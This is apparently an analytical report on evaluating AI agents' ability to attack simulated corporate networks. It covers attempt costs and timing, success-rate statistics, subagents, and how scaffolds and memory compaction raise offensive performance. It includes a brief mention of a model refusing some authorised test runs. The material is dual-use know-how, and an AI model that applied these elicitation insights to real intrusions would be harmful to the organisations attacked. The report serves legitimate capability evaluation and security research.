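The elapsed time of an attempt has four main parts:

elapsed time = reading and writing by the model + waiting for tools + waiting for the provider + stops and restarts

Help Net Security and Bowley give only totals. Figures for individual attempts can't be calculated from them, because very different attempts could add up to the same total.

The illustrative agent from the previous section, whose record grows by 1,000 tokens a turn and shrinks when the model summarises it, would take about 1,050 turns to use 73.1 million tokens. Over 15.4 hours, that is 53 seconds per turn. If the model writes 600 tokens per turn at an assumed 60 tokens per second, writing takes 10 seconds, and the other 43 are spent reading input, running tools and waiting in queues. If it writes 3,000 tokens per turn, most of them reasoning that the scaffold then discards, writing takes 50 of the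 53 seconds.

Doubling the model's writing speed would shorten an attempt by about an hour and a half in the first case and by more than seven hours in the second.

Tools can take a long time without using many tokens. A network scan may have to wait for a timeout whenever a firewall silently drops its packets. Guessing the password behind a stolen hash (its scrambled form) can take hours, particularly if the agent's virtual machine has no graphics processor. On Zero Energy, the agent only had to recover the administrator's hash, not crack it, though it may have had to crack others along the way.

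Mathur notes that the agents had no internet access. This probably also affected the times, because they could not download missing tools or look up documentation. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that the agents built or repaired their own tools, which uses turns that an attacker with internet access might save.

Whether a wait is cheap depends on how the agent handles it. An agent that starts a one-hour job and issues a single command to wait for it uses one or two turns. If it checks the job every minute instead, it takes 60 turns and rereads a record of about 70,000 tokens each time:

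60 × 70,000 = 4.2 million tokens

At $2.30 per million tokens, an hour spent waiting for a job to finish costs about $10. This is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's overall hourly rate, so a high number of tokens per hour does not prove that an agent is making progress. A scaffold that wakes the agent when the job ends avoids most of this cost, but the job still takes just as long.

How long an attempt waits for the provider depends on how many attempts run at once. Twelve simultaneous attempts, each using 4.7 million tokens per hour, would need about 57 million tokens per hour, or nearly a million a minute. Providers commonly limit how many tokens one customer can use per minute. If the limit is lower than the campaign needs, the attempts slow one another down, and running more in parallel stops saving time. A model tested before its release may also run on different hardware from the public version,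 and therefore at a different speed.

Restarts are the only part with any count, which is one infrastructure fault in GPT-6 Astra's twelve attempts. If the medians are close to the averages, the two Astra models ran for roughly 650 hours in total with that one fault. At that rate, a fault would interrupt about 2% of 15.4-hour attempts and 6–7% of 42.6-hour attempts, but one fault is far too few for a reliable rate.

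A fault wastes more time if nobody is there to notice it. A 15.4-hour attempt that starts at nine in the morning ends after midnight, and a 42.6-hour attempt runs through most of two nights. If the range breaks at eight in the evening and nobody looks until nine the next morning, the campaign loses 13 hours in addition to the work already done. Restarting then takes another full attempt. Continuing from a saved state is quicker, but only if the evaluators can restore the agent's record and every host to the same moment.

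Evaluators could measure most of these parts by having the scaffold record, on every turn, when it sends the request, when the model's first and last tokens arrive, and when the resulting command finishes. The delay before the first token includes both queueing and the model's reading, so separating them would need figures from the provider. The remaining intervals show how long the model spends writing and how long the tools take. Logging one complete attempt this way would show whether faster hosting could shorten the trial.

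### Can subagents shorten an attempt?

A lead agent can give parts of the work to subagents, which are additional copies of a model, each with its own instructions and record. Because subagents work at the same time on the same range, they could shorten an individual attempt, which running a batch of attempts in parallel does not do.

How much time subagents save depends on how much of the work can be divided:

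new time = time for work in sequence + (time for divisible work ÷ number of subagents)

If 40% of a 15.4-hour attempt is independent work, such as examining several hosts or testing several ideas, four subagents would cut that part from 6.2 hours to 1.5 and the whole attempt to 10.8. No number of subagents could bring the attempt below 9.2 hours, because the other 60% has to happen in order.

Most steps on The Last Ones depend on earlier ones, which limits how much time subagents can save by working in parallel. Zero Energy has no planned route, and AISI describes the Astra models forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them. Several subagents could test different hypotheses at once, so more of the work may be divisible there. However, the press accounts don't mention subagents, and the published hours can't be used to measure the time saved.

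Subagents can use more or fewer tokens in total than a single agent, though people usually expect them to use more tokens and take fewer hours. One agent that starts with an empty record and adds 1,000 tokens a turn uses 7.3 million tokens over 120 turns. Four subagents that take 30 turns each use 1.9 million in total, because none of them accumulates a long record to reread. Giving each one a 10,000-token briefing, which it rereads every turn, adds 1.2 million and brings the total to 3.1 million, less than half of what the single agent used.

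That example assumes the four subagents do exactly the work the single agent would have done. In practice, they may repeat each other's scans. If the single agent's first idea would have worked, testing the other three ideas is unnecessary, so the attempt uses more tokens to find the answer sooner. Subagents sharing a range can also interfere with one another. One might crash a service that another is examining or use up an account's permitted login attempts.

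A trial could measure the trade-off by running the same model with and without subagents on fresh copies of the same range and recording hours, tokens and successes. Hours alone could be misleading, because subagents that finish sooner but fail more often may not reduce the time per success.

### What the prices leave out

Small assumptions can reverse the result when a model's price is compared with an expert's wage. Bowley estimates that a human would have been cheaper than Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. He starts from the $80 Opus 4.6 attempt and multiplies by five for Mythos Preview's higher price per token. Allowing for more tokens on the later steps brings his estimate to $880 per attempt. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, that comes to roughly $2,900–3,500 per success, compared with his estimate of $1,750–2,625 for 14 hours of a human expert's work.

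Bowley probably allows for too many extra tokens. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt, about as many as the Opus 4.6 attempt had already used, but Bowley's $880 implies more than twice that number. At five times the price of Opus 4.6, an attempt using the full budget would cost about $425. Ten attempts would cost $4,250, or about $1,400 per success, which is below Bowley's estimate for the human. AISI's later estimate of 20 hours of expert time would raise the human's cost to between $2,500 and $3,800 at the same hourly rates.

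Neither calculation is precise. The fivefold price may not apply equally to cached, new and output tokens, and AISI estimated the human times rather than measuring them in recorded attempts. Bowley also assumes that the expert always succeeds. Still, his comparison depends heavily on the extra tokens, which the cap should have prevented.

The published prices leave out the cost of expert time, which can be estimated from his hourly rates of $125–190. At those rates, an hour of an expert's time costs about as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt, so spending an hour setting up and checking each attempt would roughly double the real cost. Choosing GLM-5.2 over Opus 4.6 for ten attempts on The Last Ones saves about $390 in tokens, which would pay for two to three hours of the expert's time.

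Building the range costs far more than running the model on it. At Bowley's rates, one specialist working full time for the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy would cost about $110,000–165,000. That is more than fifty times the price of twelve median attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra. Public-sector salaries may well be lower, but AISI also worked with SpecterOps, so one person's time probably understates the work involved. Testing later models on the same range spreads this cost, but only if the range stays hard enough to be useful.

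Machine costs rise with the length of an attempt, even while the agent isn't using tokens. A range of 20 hosts, about the size of The Last Ones, uses 308 host-hours in a 15.4-hour attempt and 852 in a 42.6-hour attempt. At an assumed 20 cents per host-hour, the machines would cost about $62 and $170. This would add 37% to the token cost at the GPT-6.2 Astra median and 40% at the GPT-6 Astra median. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, even a ten-hour attempt would cost about $40 in machines and $1.19 in tokens, so a cheaper model would hardly reduce the total.

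## How many attempts give a stable success rate?

Ten attempts, the number AISI has usually run with recent models on The Last Ones, can leave a success rate uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. If an agent succeeds in five of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. Reducing that margin to 10 points takes about 96 attempts.

Attempts that start identically can end differently because a language model chooses its words partly at random, and one early choice can change the rest of the attack. *AgentCyberRange* describes two attempts in which GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerable message server. In one, it tried the public attack toolkit Metasploit and failed, while in the other it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine.

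### From a count to an interval

The simplest statistical model treats attempts like tosses of a biased coin. Each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, regardless of how the others went. The probability of exactly *x* successes in *n* attempts is then given by the binomial formula:

P(*x*) = [*n*! ÷ (*x*! × (*n* − *x*)!)] × *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*)

The part in square brackets is the number of orders in which the successes and failures can occur. For an agent with a true success rate of 30%, the probability of exactly three successes in ten attempts is 120 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 27%. The same agent has a 5% chance of six or more successes and a 3% chance of none. An agent with a true rate of 50% gets exactly three successes 12% of the time, so a result of 3 out of 10 doesn't rule out that rate.

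A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval sets each limit separately. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower limit is 7%, the true rate at which the probability of three *or more* successes is 2.5%. The upper limit is 65%, the true rate at which the probability of three *or fewer* is 2.5%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more, so they tend to be wide.

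The Wilson interval is usually narrower. It includes every rate *p* for which the observed share of successes is within 1.96 standard errors of *p*:

|*x* ÷ *n* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

It covers the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some values of *p*. Both methods work better for small samples than the common textbook formula, which uses the observed rate instead of *p* under the square root. If an agent succeeds in 12 of 12 attempts, the textbook formula gives 100% plus or minus zero.

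The coin-toss model fits only if evaluators keep the AI model, scaffold and settings the same and nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. If ten copies of a range share a broken service, evaluators may learn little more from ten failures than from one.

### What the published counts support

The following intervals are calculated from the published counts. Few of the underlying reports give intervals for their range results.

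| Model and range | Successes | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 0–28% |
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | 2–40% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview (earlier version), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview (later version), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 31–83% |
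| Mythos Preview (later version), Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 76–100% |

AISI states that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 had already had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, so its result is zero. The GPT-5.5 result comes from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

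Counting GPT-6 Astra's one interrupted attempt as a failure would give 11 of 12 and an exact interval of 62–100%.

Twelve successes in a row don't prove near-perfect reliability, because an agent that fails a quarter of its attempts would still have a streak that long about 3% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra would need 72 successes in a row to raise the lower limit of the exact confidence interval for its success rate to 95%.

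The intervals account only for chance variation between attempts, not for a token cap that was too low or a scaffold that held the model back. Engadget quotes AISI's view that the Astra models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it has shown. That judgement is about the test conditions, so an interval calculated from the counts can't reflect it.

### Was the later version better?

The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts at The Last Ones and the earlier version in three of ten, but these counts alone don't show that the later version was better. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven if the two versions were equally good. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, and 31,060 of them (18%) give the earlier version three or fewer successes. Counting equally uneven splits in the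 other direction doubles the probability to 37%. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant only if this probability, the *p*-value, is below 5%.

A *p*-value of 0.37 also isn't evidence that the versions were equally good. The later version's observed success rate was 30 percentage points higher, but combining the two Wilson intervals gives a 95% interval for the true difference of about −12 to +60 points, so the later version could be slightly worse or much better.

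Other evidence makes a real improvement likely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger version in April, and describes the early one as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The Decoder reports that the later version also solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did. If the earlier version had ten attempts there too, the comparison is 0 successes against 3, with a *p*-value of 0.21. That result is also weak by itself, but it too suggests an improvement.

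With ten attempts per model, Fisher's test detects only very large differences:

| Successes by the older model | Successes the newer model needs for *p* below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

By this standard, Kimi K3's single success is clearly below the 7 of 10 that UK AISI and CAISI report for one of the best models (*p* = 0.02). The difference from the other model's 6 of 10 is just short of clear (*p* = 0.06). UK AISI and CAISI describe Kimi K3 as performing "significantly below" the leading models on this range, but they don't report a statistical test for that claim.

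The 7 of 10 result may also be partly luck, because the best result out of several tends to overstate the true rate. UK AISI and CAISI mention four publicly released closed-weight models that have solved the range. If each model had a true success rate of 50% and made ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded seven or more times would be 53%.

The gap between the models on Zero Energy is large enough to detect with very few attempts. The published accounts don't give the number of attempts GPT-5.6 Sol had, but three failures in three attempts would be enough to distinguish it from GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in 12 of 12 (*p* of about 0.002). Success counts can't separate the two Astra models, since neither failed a completed attempt. Their hours and costs are more informative for that comparison.

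### How many attempts each question needs

How many attempts an evaluator needs depends on whether they want to know if the model can succeed at all, how often it succeeds, or whether it outperforms another model.

One confirmed success is enough to show that a model can succeed. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy on its first try. That single attempt gives almost no information about the success rate, though, because the exact 95% confidence interval for 1 success in 1 attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%.

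Failures can't prove that success is impossible. They can only make a high success rate implausible. After ten failures, a true rate of 31% is still just inside the exact interval, since an agent with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 2.5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, an evaluator needs this many attempts:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

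That comes to 9 attempts for an agent with a true success rate of 30%, 29 for one at 10%, 59 at 5% and 299 at 1%. Evaluators therefore have to decide before starting how low a success rate still matters. A 5% success rate may matter a great deal if an attacker can easily retry, but ten attempts would all fail 60% of the time.

**How often does it succeed?** The number of attempts depends on the margin of error an evaluator will accept:

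*n* ≈ 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ margin²

A rate near 50% needs the most attempts, so it is a safe assumption when the true rate is unknown.

| Attempts | Margin near 50% | Highest plausible rate if none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±44 points | 52% |
| 10 | ±31 points | 31% |
| 24 | ±20 points | 14% |
| 50 | ±14 points | 7% |
| 96 | ±10 points | 4% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many attempts. For an agent that succeeds about 90% of the time, a margin of 10 percentage points takes only about 35 attempts.

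**Is it better than the last model?** Comparisons usually need more attempts, because both success rates are uncertain. Evaluators normally plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. For true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the simplest planning formula is

attempts per model ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes about 40 attempts per model, or nearly 50 with Fisher's test, which is more cautious. Distinguishing 30% from 50% takes about 90, and 50% from 60% about 385. With ten attempts per model, Fisher's test has only about a 12% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%. AISI was therefore unlikely to get a clear result from comparing the two Mythos Preview versions, even if the later one was twice as reliable.

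At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, 40 attempts would cost about $6,700 in tokens, which is small compared with the cost of building Zero Energy. The evaluators also need similarly reliable results for the older model. If the older model made only ten attempts, each extra attempt with the new model helps less, because the uncertainty in the older model's success rate remains.

### How many attempts evaluators run

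AISI gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten full-length runs each on The Last Ones. Older models such as Opus 4.5 had only five runs long enough to finish the range, because their other 15 stopped at 10 million tokens. A model that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as 52%.

McFadyen and colleagues also use five attempts per model in their analysis of the range. On Zero Energy, both Astra models had twelve attempts, slightly more than AISI's usual ten.

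AISI runs fewer attempts per task on its isolated puzzles, but it has many more tasks. Its charts for the easier puzzles show averages over ten runs for models up to Claude 4 Opus and five for models from GPT-5 onwards. In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, or 350 attempts in total. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, each model could use at most 875 million tokens, less than the billion allowed for ten runs on The Last Ones. For that set of tasks, the average success rate over 350 attempts has a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points. One attempt at a long range can use as many tokens as 40 attempts at these puzzles, which helps to explain why success rates on ranges are much less precise.

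*AgentCyberRange* gives each agent three attempts per task. It limits each attempt on its eight internal networks to 500 actions and two hours, far shorter than AISI's range attempts. Rankings based on one attempt differ markedly from those based on the average of all three:

| Model | One attempt | Average of three | Success in any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
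| Qwen-3.7-Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |

GPT-5.5 comes first either way. Opus 4.7 moves from joint fourth to second, and DeepSeek V4-Pro from last to fourth. Three attempts are still too few to rank the middle group, because four models' averages are within four percentage points of one another.

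Opus 4.7's figures exclude 12 trials in which it refused to continue for safety reasons. That makes sense for measuring what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. But a refusal, unlike a broken server, is the model's own behaviour, and a user would count the attempt as a failure.

The published range results also differ in how they show uncertainty. UK AISI and CAISI give 95% confidence intervals for ExploitBench, a set of 41 exploit-writing tasks, but not for The Last Ones. AISI's chart for Mythos Preview shades the area between the best and worst runs. As evaluators add attempts, this gap can only stay the same or grow, whereas a confidence interval, which the shading can look like, narrows. A model with ten runs may therefore appear less consistent than one with five because it had more chances to do unusually well or badly.

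### What the number of completed steps adds

A success rate counts all failures the same, but the average number of completed steps reflects how far the attempts got. An agent that stalls at step 4 and one that stalls at step 31 both score zero successes, although the second nearly finished.

On The Last Ones, stronger models also got further in their failed attempts. The earlier Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts and completed all 32 steps in three of them, so its seven failures averaged about 18. The same calculation gives about 15 steps for Kimi K3's nine failures. UK AISI and CAISI report an average of 28.5 steps for the leading models. If that average covers the two models that succeeded in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts, their seven combined failures averaged 22 steps.

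An agent that stalls at step 9 misses the next 23 steps because of one failure, so the steps in an attempt should not be counted as separate observations. Treating Mythos Preview's ten attempts at 32 steps as 320 trials with 220 successes would give a success rate of 69% with a misleadingly small margin of error of 5 points, or 1.6 steps.

Each attempt counts as one independent observation. AISI gives the average for Mythos Preview but not the result of each run, so this example uses invented results with the same average. Three of the ten attempts reach step 32, and the other seven reach steps 9, 13, 16, 18, 20, 23 and 25. The standard deviation is 8.3 steps, and the standard error of the average is 8.3 ÷ √10, or 2.6. With the usual correction for a small sample, the margin is about 5.9 steps, more than three times the margin calculated by treating steps as independent.

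McFadyen and colleagues also group the 32 steps into nine milestones, but five attempts still provide five independent observations whether evaluators score them by step or by milestone.

Step averages can still make a comparison between models more sensitive. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Opus 4.6 in none, with a *p*-value of 0.21. They averaged 22 and 16 steps, respectively. If both models' results had a standard deviation of 8 steps, the *p*-value for the averages would be about 0.11, which is stronger but still inconclusive evidence. The calculation needs the result of each attempt, so evaluators should publish these along with the average.

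The average number of steps completed can also hide whether a model ever takes over the network. A model that completes 22 steps in every attempt never does, yet it has the same average as a model that finishes the attack in half its attempts and stalls at step 12 in the others.

### Success within several attempts

An attacker who can retry cares less about the success rate of one attempt than about the chance that at least one of several succeeds. If attempts are independent and have the same success rate, the chance of success within *k* attempts is

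1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Retries greatly help an unreliable agent. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 66% chance of succeeding within three attempts and a 97% chance within ten. But uncertainty in the per-attempt success rate makes these figures uncertain too. Using the interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts, the chance of success within three attempts ranges from 19% to 96%.

Evaluators can also estimate the chance of at least one success in three attempts directly from their results. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten Mythos Preview attempts. Of these, 35 contain no success, so the other 85, or 71%, contain at least one. The formula gives 66% because it treats the observed 30% success rate as the true rate. The direct count has no systematic error, but with ten attempts it is nearly as uncertain as the formula's estimate.

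The formula does not work when the success rate is an average over tasks of different difficulty. In *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 averaged a 31.7% success rate on the internal networks. If every target had been equally hard, three attempts should have compromised 68% of them. They compromised only 43.9%, because the agent succeeded on mostly the same targets each time. The published percentages fit a total of 41 targets, of which GPT-5.5 compromised 18 at least once and 23 never. It compromised the 18 targets in just over two of three attempts on average.

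Qwen-3.7-Max's figures show even less benefit from retrying. It compromised 19.5% of targets in one attempt and the same percentage in at least one of three attempts. If the single attempt was one of those three, the other two compromised no additional targets.

Retries helped more when the agents attacked web applications. GPT-5.5 found 31 of 110 vulnerabilities over three attempts, but it found 14 of the 31 in only one attempt. A single attempt would have missed a substantial share of what the agent could find.

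On a real network, the attempts may not be independent either. Defenders who notice a failed intrusion can close the route it used, which makes the next attempt harder. On a range, evaluators reset everything and nobody learns from the last attack. A high chance of success within ten attempts on a range therefore applies mainly to an attacker whose failures go unnoticed, or who has ten similar networks to try.

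### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators need to set the number of attempts before they see any results. If they instead stop at the first success or after ten failures, and report successes divided by attempts, an agent with a true success rate of 30% would have an average reported rate of 51%. The average is too high because a success on the first attempt is reported as 100%, with no later attempts that could fail and lower it.

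Evaluators can stop at the first success if they only want to know whether a model can succeed at all, but they should then report "succeeded on attempt 4" instead of "succeeded in 25% of attempts". They can still estimate a rate if they plan to stop after a fixed number of successes greater than one, and subtract one from both the successes and the attempts to remove the bias. For example, if they plan to stop at the third success and it comes on the tenth attempt, the estimate is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%, instead of 30%.

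Comparisons have a similar problem if an evaluator tests for a difference after every few attempts and stops as soon as the *p*-value falls below 0.05, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. Statistical methods for planned interim checks keep the overall risk at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

A plan can still adapt to results. For example, evaluators could commit to ten attempts and add 19 more only if all ten fail. An agent with a true success rate of 10% would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 29 attempts. This approach saves tokens on capable models without letting anyone decide midway which result to report. Evaluators should also specify in the plan which attempts count, since including those used to choose the best scaffold would bias the rate upwards.

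### Why one range can't stand in for other networks

Repeating attempts on one range measures how reliably an agent can break into that range, but no number of attempts there can show how many other networks it could break into. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of all company networks and always fails on the other half. Twelve attempts on any one network would give either 12 successes or none, and neither result would show that the agent's success rate across networks is 50%.

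To estimate an average across networks, evaluators need several ranges that resemble those networks. The variance of the estimate, which is its standard error squared, has two parts:

variance = (variance between ranges ÷ number of ranges) + (variance within ranges ÷ total attempts)

More attempts on the same range reduce only the second part. In an invented example, an agent succeeds 50% of the time on average, and its true success rate has a standard deviation of 30 points from one network to another. Twelve attempts could then give these results:

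| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 range, 12 attempts | 32 points |
| 4 ranges, 3 attempts each | 19 points |
| 12 ranges, 1 attempt each | 14 points |

Even a thousand attempts on a single range would leave the error at 30 points. Using more ranges would reduce it, but each takes months of expert work to build, so evaluators have a practical reason to repeat attempts on the few they have.

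Success varies widely between ranges. In *AgentCyberRange*, the best agents compromised nearly everything on some of the eight networks but got no further than the entry point on others. The three attempts per network help show how consistent an agent is, but the effective sample size for predicting its performance on a new network is closer to the eight networks than to the 24 attempts.

Every attempt on Zero Energy also took place under the same unusual conditions. Help Net Security notes that the network was small, had no real users or cloud identity services, and lacked the old, forgotten systems that build up in a real company. Its software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Twelve attempts on the same misconfigured range can't show how often the models would have succeeded without the misconfiguration.

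Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the Zero Energy result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. Because this is a share of networks rather than of attempts, estimating it would require testing a representative selection of them.

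## How much work goes into the agent before the counted attempts begin?

Preparing the agent can take longer than running the counted attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so five practice attempts of that length would take 77 hours if each built on the one before. A batch of counted attempts run in parallel could finish in a day or two.

A poor scaffold can hide most of what a model can do. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4 on 40 simulated networks. The model broke into 37 of them with one scaffold and 3 with another.

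### The tuning cycle

Elicitation is usually a cycle of pilots, which are attempts meant to improve the setup rather than estimate a success rate. After each pilot, evaluators read the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and what its commands returned. They work out whether the model or the scaffold caused any failure, change one thing and run another pilot.

If a network scan needs 20 minutes but the scaffold stops every command after 10, the agent never gets the result, however capable the model is. A single pilot run is enough to find this fault. If the scan finishes but the agent misses the vulnerable server in the output, the failure comes from the model, though better instructions might still help.

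Singer and colleagues diagnosed failures systematically. They wrote a reference solution for each network and compared it with the logs of the best existing scaffold. Depending on the model and network, 47–90% of the tasks the scaffold attempted were irrelevant to the attack, 6–41% were relevant but attempted with the wrong commands, and 1–30% were completed. Irrelevant tasks call for better planning and wrong commands call for better tools, so an evaluator who knows only that an attempt failed can't tell which to work on. Zero Energy has no planned route to compare with, so evaluators can see that a command failed but can't always tell whether the idea behind it was good.

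Reading transcripts is slow too. The illustrative agent from earlier sections, which adds 1,000 tokens to its record each turn, produces about a million tokens of new text in a 73-million-token attempt. That is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Evaluators wouldn't read every line of scan output, but they need some way to find the important parts. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps them follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. The software behind *AgentCyberRange* records how each run ended, for example by timeout, login failure or running out of steps, so evaluators can set aside broken runs before reading.

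The main settings to tune are these:

| Setting | Fault a pilot might reveal | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent writes faulty exploits from scratch | Add a maintained toolkit with short usage notes |
| Instructions | The agent gives up early or stops at a partial result | State the whole objective and tell it to keep going |
| Reasoning effort (how much the model thinks in text before acting) | The agent plans badly, or deliberates over trivial commands | Raise or lower the effort |
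| Memory | The agent loses a password it found hours ago | Add a notes file or change how the scaffold shortens the record |
| Time limits on commands | Scans stop before they finish | Extend the limit or run long jobs in the background |
| Retries | A brief provider error ends the attempt | Resend failed requests automatically |

Agents can quit too early. In Singer and colleagues' trials, PentestGPT, an older scaffold that relies on a human to enter its commands, never got past six commands before it quit.

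The settings also affect one another. For instance, more reasoning can fill the record faster, which makes the memory settings matter more. Changing one setting at a time shows what helped but can miss a good combination, and testing every combination usually takes too much time or money. Singer and colleagues calculated that running 9 systems with 10 models on 40 networks, five times each, could take 937 days and cost $270,000. They instead compared the existing scaffolds on ten networks and ran only the best one on all 40.

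### Compaction

A long attempt on a range depends heavily on compaction, which summarises old turns so that the record fits in the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Without compaction, the illustrative agent with a 200,000-token window would have to stop after 200 turns and 20 million tokens. AISI used a compaction tool so that its agents could make use of 50 million tokens on isolated cyber tasks, and Irregular took a similar approach.

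Compaction is still useful with a larger window. With a window of a million tokens, the same agent would reach a cap of 100 million tokens after only about 450 turns, before the window was full. If the scaffold compacted the record at 130,000 tokens, the agent would get about 1,440 turns before reaching the cap.

Compacting more often buys still more turns but risks losing more information. If every summary is 10,000 tokens long, the two thresholds below compare as follows over 100 million tokens:

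| Compaction threshold | Turns | Summaries | Chance that an early detail survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 tokens | about 1,440 | 11 | 90% |
| 60,000 tokens | about 2,800 | 56 | 57% |

The last column assumes that each summary has a 99% chance of keeping a given detail, such as a password from the first hour. That figure is invented, but small losses add up over many summaries. Knowing what to keep is also hard, because a password may look unimportant until the agent reaches the machine it opens.

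A scaffold can avoid some of this loss by storing facts outside the record. The simplest way is a notes file that the agent can reopen. Singer and colleagues' scaffold, also called Incalmo, keeps a database of hosts, services and stolen credentials. It updates the database from command output, and the model can query it. Keeping clutter out of the record also helps. In one of Singer and colleagues' trials with a plain shell, a single command returned over 30,000 characters of file paths, about a fifth of everything the agent had accumulated after 108 commands.

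### How much difference a scaffold makes

The clearest evidence on multi-host attacks comes from Singer and colleagues' comparison of two scaffolds with the same model. One was a plain command shell with a prompt that an expert at a leading AI company helped write. The other was Incalmo, in which the model chooses high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another host, and conventional programs carry them out. Each scaffold had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each of 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts.

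The headline result, 37 networks for Incalmo against 3 for the plain shell, uses a lenient definition of success: the agent had to capture at least one important host or data set in at least one of its five trials. The gap is also large per trial. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks and in one to four trials on another nine, or 75–88% of its 200 trials. The plain shell succeeded in one to four trials on three networks and in none on the rest, or 1.5–6% of its trials. Incalmo captured every important host and data set on only nine networks, even with all five trials combined.

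Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered, using ten of the networks:

- Without the high-level tasks, none of the ten models they tried succeeded on any network, although the models could still choose from 19 lower-level actions.
- Without direct access to the database and a service that suggests attack paths, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks.
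- With the complete scaffold, all ten models succeeded on 6 to 9 of the ten networks. Small models with Incalmo did better than large ones with the plain shell.

In a smaller test on three networks, they replaced the conventional programs with agents running Sonnet 3.5, and the system failed on all three.

These results suggest that much of the attacking skill was in the programs, which include a library of known exploits. Incalmo's score is therefore good evidence of what someone with Incalmo could do, but weaker evidence of what Sonnet 4 could do alone. The same team built the scaffold and the networks, and the networks all contain known vulnerabilities, so the scaffold may suit them unusually well. The gap between what a model can do with and without ready-made attacks is probably smaller for current models, since Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones with a simple scaffold that lacked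 Incalmo's library.

*AgentCyberRange* can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's in most of its comparisons. It ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, the Qwen and Kimi models in their developers' own tools, and Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.5's large lead could come from the model, from Codex or from how well the two work together. Only the three models run in Claude Code shared a scaffold, and their results were close, though Claude Code may suit Anthropic's own model best.

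The same benchmark gives some evidence that a specialised scaffold isn't always enough. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing, failed on the cases that all six other systems had failed. It handled basic exploration but, like the others, did not search compromised machines thoroughly for passwords. These were the hardest cases, so a specialised scaffold could still help on networks that agents break into some of the time.

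In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) report up to "2.6× variance" depending on how well the scaffold is matched to the model. It is unclear whether the success rate changed by that factor or only the spread of results. They found this in contests where agents defend their own services while attacking their opponents', which is a different task from breaking into a range. The team also develops its own scaffold, so it has an interest in the finding that scaffolds matter.

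AISI's tests with Irregular, like *AgentCyberRange*, could not precisely separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the Zero Energy results. Both Astra models already succeeded in every completed run, so a better scaffold could only make them faster or cheaper to run. It could, however, allow GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed, to succeed.

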